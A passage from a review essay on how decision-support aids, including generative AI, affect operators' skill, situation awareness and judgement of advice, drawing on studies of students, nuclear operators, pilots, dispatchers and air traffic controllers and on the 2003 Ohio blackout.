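An aid can also improve skill, by explaining things or showing people what they missed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen half use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

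This fits poorly with a simple version of the generation effect, because students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading, yet learned more. The difference in tests may explain this. Contractor and Reyes asked multiple-choice questions about facts and concepts, which suit someone who has read more, while the Turkish pupils had to solve problems. How students used AI also seemed to matter, though again they chose this themselves. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains on the test a week later, whereas those who had AI write for them produced slightly better essays at first but lost that advantage once they had to write alone.

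Hints can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practise mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from a human tutor, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly. Even an aid meant for teaching may not produce such gains. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports a randomised study in which neuroscience students with access to a tutoring mode did somewhat better than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

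Contractor and Reyes cite research in which AI helped customer support agents learn on the job. Support agents have many similar conversations and soon find out whether a suggestion worked. Control rooms provide some feedback of this kind. When an air traffic controller thinks of an instruction, a "what-if" probe can show whether it would create a conflict. A tool that lists finished plans gives less of this feedback because the operator has not made a plan for it to correct, though it may introduce them to switching arrangements they would never have considered.

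### The Competence Shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models mathematically how AI advice narrows what engineers think of during hazard analysis, when they list the ways a design could cause harm. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's list will tend to stay within its categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers who see how fast the AI works may also allow less time for the analysis.

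In the model, a machine finds a share *m* of all hazards and an engineer working alone would find a share *h*. When the engineer starts from the machine's list, only a fraction *r* of that ability remains for finding what the machine missed. Together they find

*Q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r* × *h*.

Siddique sets *m* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85. The fraction *r* is the product of 0.8 for staying within the categories, 0.3 for time spent checking, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. That makes *r* about 0.1 and *Q* 0.68, so the engineer finds fewer hazards with the machine than without it.

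None of these numbers comes from measurements of engineers, as Siddique acknowledges. The most important is 0.3, which is based on the assumptions that people spend 70 per cent of their effort on checking and that they find hazards in proportion to the effort they have left. Real searches usually have diminishing returns because people find the obvious hazards first, so someone with 30 per cent of their effort left would probably find well over 30 per cent of the hazards they would otherwise find. The model also assumes that the engineer keeps every correct item on the machine's list.

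With these numbers, the formula implies that starting from the machine's list does harm unless the machine alone finds at least 84 per cent of hazards. (The paper gives 74 per cent, which does not follow from its formula.) The 84 per cent threshold is close to the engineer's own 85 per cent because, when people add almost nothing to the machine's list, the result is only about as good as what the machine finds alone.

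Siddique compares this arrangement with others and recommends choosing one to suit each task, but two of the figures behind the comparison are doubtful. When people and machine work separately and then pool their findings, the model gives 88 per cent, but that figure assumes three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84 per cent, which is less than the engineer finds alone. This is impossible, because adding the machine's findings cannot remove any of the engineer's. When one engineer makes a list first and the machine then looks for gaps, the model gives 90 per cent. Siddique says that time pressure affects this arrangement too but leaves it out of the calculation. Including even the mildest pressure assumed elsewhere in the paper would lower the figure to 81 per cent.

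The model also describes only a single analysis, so it cannot show whether engineers lose skill over the years. But if the share an engineer found unaided fell from 85 to 50 per cent, the share found when starting from the machine's list would drop only from 68 to about 67 per cent. The exact figures mean little, but aided performance would also change little in any arrangement where the person adds little to the aid's work. An organisation that monitors only aided performance could therefore miss a serious loss of unaided performance. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes a similar point about competitive programmers, who can produce the same work with AI while differing in the skill they have acquired.

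### What carries over to control rooms

The best evidence of harm comes from the learning experiments, which apply mainly to trainees. They suggest that trainees will be less able to produce their own diagnoses or plans if an aid supplies finished ones, but not necessarily if it explains or gives hints. However, the experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none of the learners had an instructor beside them for months, as trainee controllers usually do. Control room trainees would also meet the same kinds of event many times, which might make up for a poor start.

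The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether advice weakens the skill of experienced operators, and colonoscopy differs from control room work in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. Endoscopists search for the same few things many times a week, whereas a grid operator may meet a particular combination of faults once a year. If an aid diagnoses the faults that time, the operator gets no practice at diagnosing them that year. But operators also have to understand the network well enough to explain an action to colleagues and check its effects, which may keep some of their knowledge in use.

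The missing study would follow operators for a year or more. Researchers would randomly assign some to work with an aid and others without it, so that changes in season, workload or staffing affected both groups. They would test everyone in a simulator without the aid, both before its introduction and every few months afterwards, and score noticing, diagnosis, planning and execution separately. The planning test would have to ask operators for their own plans, because choosing from a list could hide the loss that the generation effect predicts. A second part would compare trainees who used the aid from the start of training with those who received it only after qualifying. A single control room has too few staff for this, so several grid or air traffic control organisations would have to run the study together.

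## How does advice change what operators know about the situation?

Operators' skills fade over months, but their situation awareness (what they know about the current state of the system) can fall within minutes if they read a recommendation instead of the displays. Advice can also raise awareness, because operators with less to work out have more time to monitor the rest of the system. Experiments have found both effects, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure awareness.

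### Measuring situation awareness

One way to measure what operators know is to freeze a simulation at a moment they cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions, such as which lines are close to their limits and which will be overloaded in ten minutes. Researchers then check the answers against the simulator's record. This gives an objective score, but it depends on memory, so an operator who has forgotten a figure but knows exactly where to find it will do badly. The method also interrupts the work and cannot be used on a real power grid, which cannot be paused.

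In a second method, the situation present assessment method (SPAM), operators answer the questions while they work, with their screens still on. Operators can look up the answers, so researchers often time the replies, assuming that someone who understands the situation well will answer quickly. But a slow reply may only mean that the operator was busy, and a question can draw the operator's attention to something they had missed.

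Researchers can also ask operators to rate themselves. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), they rate ten aspects of the situation and their own state, and the score is

*U* − (*D* − *S*).

Here *U* is how well operators feel they understand the situation, *D* is how demanding it seems, and *S* is how much attention they could give it. If an aid lowers an operator's ratings of instability, complexity and variability by one point each, the score rises by three points, even if the operator knows no more about the plant than before. People also cannot report information they do not know they missed.

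Eye tracking records where operators look and for how long. It can show that an operator never looked at the network diagram, but not whether an operator who did look understood it. A long gaze may mean interest or confusion.

Some experiments infer awareness from mistakes. If a person follows wrong advice, the researchers conclude that the person did not realise it was wrong. This inference is reasonable, but they cannot then use low awareness to explain the same mistakes.

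### Out of the loop

Human factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of work that a machine has been doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, software that applies experts' rules, and varied how much control the people kept. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

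This is mildly encouraging for parallel advice, provided that the operator keeps working on the situation once the advice is on the screen.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if the machine did more within a stage of the task or covered later stages. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so they worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating conditions that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation went with a better result and −1 if every increase went with a worse one, but it does not measure how much better or worse the results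 were.

With more automation, people generally performed better while the machine worked (average tau +0.51) but worse when it broke down and they had to take over (average tau −0.34). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. Situation awareness also tended to decline with more automation (average tau −0.29), though this result only just reached statistical significance.

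The trade-off looked strongest in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also help to choose or carry out the action. With the added help, routine performance tended to improve (tau = +0.68), but performance after a breakdown tended to worsen (tau = −0.90). Onnasch and her colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves. They think producing it also keeps people aware of the situation and so helps them take over. If they are right, tools that recommend plans, such as TenneT's GridOptions, carry more risk than tools that only flag overloads.

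However, this is much weaker evidence than a tau of −0.90 suggests. According to the results table in the meta-analysis, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. The team also noticed the boundary only after looking at the data, so the boundary needs testing on new experiments.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

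Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of these 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four used military personnel with no expertise in the task. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that it changed significantly with automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning had come to doubt the theory after years of research with realistic simulators. Their slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list studies going back to 1997, many of them at the Halden reactor project's simulator in Norway. Their essay adds one of their own studies to the comparison. In that study, licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, with four levels of automation for carrying out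 procedures. The table compares the results with the averages from the meta-analysis, with the number of experiments in brackets.

| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau in the meta-analysis | Tau for licensed nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 (16) | 0 |
| Performance after a breakdown | −0.34 (9) | no result given |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 (12) | 0 |
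| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11) | +1 |

Automation had a large positive effect on the operators' awareness, accounting for roughly 30 per cent of the variation that other factors did not explain. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) presented a full test of the trade-off theory with expert operators in a nuclear simulator, and concluded that the trade-offs are absent in complex work settings.

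In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and two others replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results all weakened that conclusion. The blank in the table supports them on one point, because the lumberjack effect is mainly a prediction about what happens when the machine fails, and the results in the essay do not cover failures. The results do count against the other half of the theory, which predicts better routine performance and lower awareness.

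Expertise is one possible reason for the different results. An experienced operator may need only a glance at the displays to rebuild a picture of the situation that a student would have to work out. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that expertise mattered, but they had only three experiments with experts. Only one of these, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation on any outcome.

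Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the student experiments also disagree with one another. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had students control a changing situation on a computer. By the meta-analysis's rankings, the students' awareness and routine performance improved with more automation, but they rated their workload as higher. The US nuclear regulator's test facility has also compared students with operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that researchers can use students in place of experts to look for safety problems related to workload. That conclusion does not extend to awareness, which depends much more on knowing the plant.

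Realism may matter as well. If an experiment gives people only one thing to control, automating it removes most of their reason to look at the screen. In a full control room, operators whose software is working through a procedure can use the time to follow the rest of the plant. That would explain why the nuclear operators' awareness rose. But those operators were also experts, so their results cannot separate the effect of realism from that of expertise.

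The third possibility is that the experiments had too few participants to be likely to detect a real effect, a problem called low statistical power. Experts are hard to recruit, and the ranking method counts every non-significant difference as a tie. A small experiment can therefore produce a tau of zero even if automation made a real difference, so the zeros from experts are weak evidence that the trade-off is absent. Low power does not explain why the nuclear operators' awareness rose, though, because that effect was large enough to detect and was the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

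On this evidence, more automation does not always lower operators' awareness. The effect probably depends on what operators do with the time they save and whether they still have a reason to look at the part of the system the machine handles.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), researchers in Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria, tested an aid much closer to those now entering control rooms. The 92 volunteers ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, using three screens and a system of 80 alarms. They were mostly chemical engineering master's students at the Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral students and professors, and their average age was 25. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures.

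The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and alarms with no order of priority. The second had alarms colour-coded by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus the aid. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore isolates the effect of the aid.

The aid uses a probability model, built from the physics of the plant, to detect readings that contradict each other, such as a valve on automatic and a nitrogen flow that is too low. The model then projects the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and selects the actions with the lowest expected cost, counting a tank explosion as about a million dollars. The model gives a range for each setting, and a second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, selects an exact value. The operator sees that value only if it falls within the range.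 In one case, the model recommended switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program selected 5.6.

Each participant faced three faults:

- The pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The backup took two minutes to start, so the participant had to slow a pump to keep the pressure up in the meantime.
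- The cooling system failed, setting off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute session.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the simulator's logs to compare the third and fourth groups, one with the aid and one without. The table shows how the groups differed.

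| Measure | Pressure controller | Nitrogen supply | Cooling and alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first control action | shorter | shorter | no significant difference |
| Time to recover | shorter | shorter | not applicable |
| Number of alarms | fewer | fewer | no significant difference |
| Accuracy of the setting | no significant difference | better | no significant difference |
| Severity of the outcome | no significant difference | milder | no significant difference |
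| Share of people who failed | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The aid clearly made people faster at the first two tasks, partly because it could report a fault before any alarm went off. During the alarm flood, when help would have been most valuable, the only clear change was that people with the aid acknowledged more alarms. The aid's model was also weakest there. The researchers had modelled the tank in detail but considered it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for this fault.

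Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, studied workload and awareness in the same two groups. They write that the aid can reduce cognitive workload, but total scores on the standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the aid were less frustrated and had slightly lower heart rates, though the heart rate difference was only borderline significant.

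They also report that the aid lowered situation awareness. People with the aid scored lower when researchers questioned them during the task, although self-ratings did not differ significantly. This is probably the most direct evidence so far of how an aid that makes recommendations affects awareness in a control room.

They asked each person three questions per scenario, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. The first two questions differed between the groups. People without the aid had to say which alarm they should check first and why, and then what had caused an alarm and what they meant to do. People with the aid answered questions about the advice instead, such as "What is the AI decision support system about?" A lower score on the advice questions may mean only that someone had not read the suggestion box.

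Everyone answered the same third question, which asked how the system would change after what they had just done. People with the aid scored significantly lower on it too, which is better evidence that they understood less. This evidence is still imperfect, because the scoring relied on judgement and the scorers almost certainly knew which group each person was in. People with the aid had also often dealt with the fault sooner, so they may have had less left to predict by the twelfth minute.

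Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, added eye tracking. They report in the abstract that awareness increased, but in their results it was lower with the aid on both measures. The eye-tracking results are easier to interpret and show that people with the aid looked mainly at the suggestion box and the control they had to adjust, and less at the procedures.

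Among people who had the aid, those who acknowledged its suggestions more often scored higher on the questions. But two of the three questions were about the advice, so people who paid attention to it would have scored higher even if engaging with it did not help them understand the plant.

Also, not everyone who had the aid used it. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, another 2024 paper from the project, reports that several people did not immediately notice a suggestion. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the aid only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow the procedures and the aid at once, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the aid. The averages for this group therefore mix people who relied on the advice with people who ignored it.

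These results apply only partly to working operators. A student with an hour's training has little knowledge to combine with a recommendation, and may follow it because there is no alternative. An operator who knows the plant could compare the advice with the displays, but may not do so if they trust the aid. None of the three scenarios took the aid away, so the experiment cannot show whether the people who used it would have coped worse without it.

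### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

Operators in a real control room may not find out that a machine has stopped, whereas people in experiments on breakdowns usually find out soon enough. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and nothing on the screens showed that it had. The account below follows the 2004 final report of the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the resulting blackout.

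The operators relied on alarms to learn that a line had tripped. They received none over the next hour and a half and took this to mean that the network was normal. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, each adding to the load on the rest. Measurements were still reaching the computer displays, so the operators could have found the disconnected lines by looking for them. But they had no reason to look, and no wall map of the network where someone might have noticed a lost line. Missing a problem because an aid did not flag it is one form of automation bias.

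People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble first. At 14:32, a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, telephoned about a shared line that had briefly tripped and reconnected. It called again at 15:19, after confirming the trip with equipment at its own end. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm, so they concluded there was no problem. Later calls came from the regional coordinator and from a nuclear plant whose staff could see the voltage swinging. The operators did not realise that their own computers were at fault until about 15:42.

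The company's computer staff had known for longer. The servers running the alarm software had failed by 14:54, and the staff restarted them but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator could not make up for this, because its own software for estimating the state of the network was not working for most of the afternoon. Just after 16:05, another major line disconnected and the failure spread across the region, leaving about 50 million people without power. The task force found that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected might have prevented the blackout.

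An alarm system is among the simplest aids. It neither diagnoses faults nor recommends actions, so according to the meta-analysis it should do relatively little harm to awareness. But the operators relied on it to detect problems, and when it failed, the absence of alarms looked just like normal operation. The callers' evidence was valuable because it came from separate instruments, yet the operators checked it against the one system that had failed.

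The lack of alarms could have warned the operators. If a control room normally receives twelve alarms an hour, at random times, the chance of half an hour without any is about 0.25 per cent, so a long silence is more likely to mean a broken alarm system than an unusually quiet network. But few people will notice missing alarms while they are busy, which is a reason to make the state of the automation visible. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out whole procedures. For an alarm system, the display can be as simple as a test alarm every few minutes and a separate device that sounds if the test does not arrive.

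## Can operators tell good advice from bad?

A wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one, so operators have to judge what it proposes. This makes it harder to catch than an alarm system that has stopped, which operators can detect with a regular test alarm. Operators can err by following bad advice or refusing good advice, and guarding against one error often means making more of the other.

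### Four outcomes

Operators can accept or reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. An acceptance rate measures only how often they accept it. Operators who accept 95 per cent of recommendations may have rejected exactly the 5 per cent that were wrong, or 5 per cent at random.

Suppose an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Operators in control room A reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the right ones, while those in control room B reject 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

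| Outcome | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 160 | 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 140 |
| Right advice rejected | 294 | 98 |
| Right advice accepted | 9,506 | 9,702 |
| Acceptance rate | 95.5% | 98.4% |

The acceptance rates are three percentage points apart, but B accepts three and a half times as many wrong recommendations as A. Operators who rejected 454 recommendations at random would have the same acceptance rate as A but catch only about nine of the 200 wrong ones.

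Counting mistakes doesn't measure judgement either, because operators who accepted everything would make only 200, fewer than A's 334 or B's 238. The harm from each mistake matters more. A rejects 196 more right recommendations than B but catches 100 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems likely on a power grid, where rejecting a good plan may mean paying for a more expensive one, but accepting a bad plan may overload a line.

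Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they respond. Applied to advice, it assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of being wrong, which is stronger on average when the advice really is wrong. The operator rejects the advice if the impression passes a threshold. Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that operators reject and *F* the share of right advice that they reject. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong, then

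*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.03) is −1.88. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which is zero when operators reject right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means operators are reluctant to reject.

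Sensitivity (*d′*) is 2.72 in control room A and 1.80 in B, and the criterion (*c*) is 0.52 in A and 1.43 in B. B's operators are therefore worse at telling good advice from bad and more reluctant to reject advice of either kind. Their lower sensitivity accounts for most of the additional wrong advice they accept. If B's managers persuaded them to object as readily as A's operators, who reject 3 per cent of right advice, they would still accept 106 of the 200 wrong recommendations.

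Few studies of professionals report both *H* and *F*. To measure both, researchers need enough wrong recommendations and an independent way to tell which ones were wrong.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias includes errors of omission, such as the Ohio operators' failure to notice the lost lines, and errors of commission, in which the operator does what the aid wrongly recommends. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick, published an experiment that produced both. Students did a simulated flight task, some with an aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed advice that contradicted their training and their instruments, which were accurate.

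A related term is complacency, which means checking a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both problems to where people direct their attention.

The students had little professional knowledge with which to judge the advice. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. An aid that detected conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable. But controllers detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with an inaccurate one. One conflict is narrow evidence, but it suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from an aid's mistakes.

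The most detailed evidence about bad recommendations comes from route planning, which resembles a grid operator's search for a way round an overloaded line. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to plan routes around storms using one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the program for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The program immediately showed the last ten a suggested route, and they could still sketch others or ask for more.

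In one case, the program's suggestion was good. A storm blocked the way, and the southern detour looked easier on the weather map, but it had headwinds, took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Of the four pilots who went south after sketching their own routes, three had not looked at the winds.

In another case, the program's automatic suggestion was poor. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route the program recommended.

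| Version of the program | Good northern route | Poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots sketched their own routes | 6 | 1 |
| Pilots could also ask for a route | 9 | 3 |
| Program suggested a route at once | 10 | 4 |

Four more pilots took the good route when the aid suggested it than with sketching alone, and three more took the poor route when the aid suggested that one. The suggestion influenced pilots about equally whether it was good or poor. If an aid is right 98 per cent of the time, this influence will usually help, but it does not protect against bad advice in the other 2 per cent.

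These are small numbers. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in their NASA report on the same study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The counts were four pilots and one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten.

The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and Layton and colleagues concluded that those who chose the poor route had not accepted it blindly. Nine of the ten who were shown the program's suggestion from the start worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several of those shown the suggestion drew a western route, rejected it because it met moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the program's eastern route. They did not examine the eastern route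 as closely. One pilot who chose it said afterwards that he would prefer the western one. Only one of the pilots who sketched without a suggestion chose the route between the two storms, and he did so by picking one waypoint at a time without comparing whole routes.

Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that a recommendation received early in a person's own evaluation affects how that person reads the situation and weighs the alternatives. Operators who receive parallel advice are in the same position, since they are usually still working on the problem when the advice appears. They may check the advice carefully and still follow it, if they fall back on it whenever an alternative has a flaw.

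### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best evidence on operators refusing good advice comes from a real dispatch room in Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer emergency medical calls, send ambulances and tell callers how to give chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed each call second by second and could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen when it identified a likely cardiac arrest.

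The model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months. It identified 85.0 per cent of the cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. Each time the model flagged a suspected arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Among the flagged calls that proved to be arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise the arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert did so 20 seconds after it appeared, and the others 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

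It looks as if dispatchers mostly ignored the alerts, and in 22 calls they failed to recognise an arrest despite an alert on the screen. However, the alerts could not have helped much. Dispatchers missed 22.5 per cent of all arrests but only 9.5 per cent of those in the group with hidden alerts, so the model was mostly flagging arrests that people would recognise anyway. Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was more than dispatchers could have gained by following every alert. By a rough calculation, the result fits anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the calls without them.

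The dispatchers had good reason to doubt the model's alerts. Cardiac arrests are so rare that most of even an accurate model's alerts will be false. Out of 10,000 calls, about 66 are arrests, and the model flags 56 of them. It also flags about 258 of the other 9,934 calls (2.6 per cent), so fewer than one alert in five is right. When the dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 56 per cent of the time.

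Ignoring the alerts could still have been a mistake, because missing a cardiac arrest has very different consequences from sending a full response to a call that does not need one. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, shown or hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. Whether this would have been worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived and who else needed the ambulances, neither of which the trial measured.

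The trial is also less informative about the opposite error. Dispatchers sent a full response to nearly two thirds of the calls that the model had wrongly flagged. Blomberg and colleagues do not give that figure separately for shown and hidden alerts, so the published numbers do not show whether the alerts led dispatchers to send some unnecessary responses.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

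Operators might refuse good advice simply because it comes from a machine. A European research project called MUFASA tested this by secretly presenting air traffic controllers with their own decisions as a machine's advice. In the experiment, described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. Two or three weeks later they worked through the same conflicts again, this time with recommendations they believed came from a machine. The researchers had rotated the traffic pattern and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised anything.

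Half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own solution, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They therefore rejected a quarter of their own solutions, or 64 of 256. (The project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61.)

This result does not establish prejudice against machines, because the experiment had no comparison in which controllers believed that a person had made the recommendation. They might have been just as critical of a colleague. The instructions also told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do it, and then encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Turning down a workable plan for one you like better is not necessarily an error.

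Another explanation is that people do not solve the same problem the same way every time. To test these possibilities, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, asked 14 Swedish controllers and trainees to resolve one conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one of four definitions, such as always steering the chosen aircraft behind the other. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Across all his studies, Westin found that controllers were consistent in the broad plan but inconsistent in details such as whether to turn left or right. A replay reproduces those details, so controllers could have rejected some of their own solutions without any prejudice.

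The researchers also told five experienced Swedish controllers that some recommendations came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, too many to show whether the label affected acceptance. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Two reported accepting advice they disagreed with. This is a further reason to distrust acceptance rates, since people may accept advice out of politeness or convenience.

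The more useful finding from Shannon is probably the 18-point gap between a controller's own solutions and a colleague's. Both kinds would keep the aircraft apart, so the gap reflects familiarity rather than whether the advice worked. Westin suggests that an aid might gain acceptance by solving problems in its user's style, at least when it is new, but warns that this could raise trust regardless of how well the aid performs. A wrong recommendation in a familiar style might then be especially hard to spot. The experiment did not test this, because none of its recommendations was wrong. It was also artificial in that traffic moved at four times normal speed, every aircraft stayed at one altitude, and controllers had 15 seconds to respond.

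### Airline dispatchers and route advice

An airline dispatcher plans flights and follows them from the company's operations centre. At Alaska Airlines, dispatchers use Flyways, a program that predicts weather and traffic and suggests changes to a route, such as a small detour to catch a better wind and save seven minutes. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, the dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of its suggestions, according to the journalist Karen Kwon in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

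Like any acceptance rate, that figure doesn't show whether dispatchers chose well. The 68 per cent of suggestions they turned down may have included unsafe routes, routes that saved too little time to bother with, and excellent routes. The airline calculates that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. This suggests that the accepted advice was useful on the whole, but the average would also include any time saved by passing too close to a storm.

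When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts for a reason, such as weather. This could help sort sensible refusals from mistaken ones if someone compared the reasons with what happened later. The software also learns from what dispatchers accept and reject. Kwon reports that some of this data has to be filtered out so that the program does not just imitate dispatchers. If it did, acceptance would probably rise, as it did for the controllers at Shannon, without the routes getting any better.

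*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that the dispatchers came to accept the tool. Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's operations centre, told Rose that it took a while to convince them that the tool would not "run rogue and make weird decisions", but that they changed their minds relatively quickly once they saw results. Rose quotes managers and the vendor's chief executive but no dispatchers. The account is evidence that acceptance grew, which would be expected if the advice was good but also if dispatchers had stopped checking it.

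TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions has a similar gap, because it included no bad plans. Meanwhile, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has awarded the maker of Flyways an $875 million contract to build a related system for the whole national airspace. Its users will include air traffic controllers.

### What moves people towards each error

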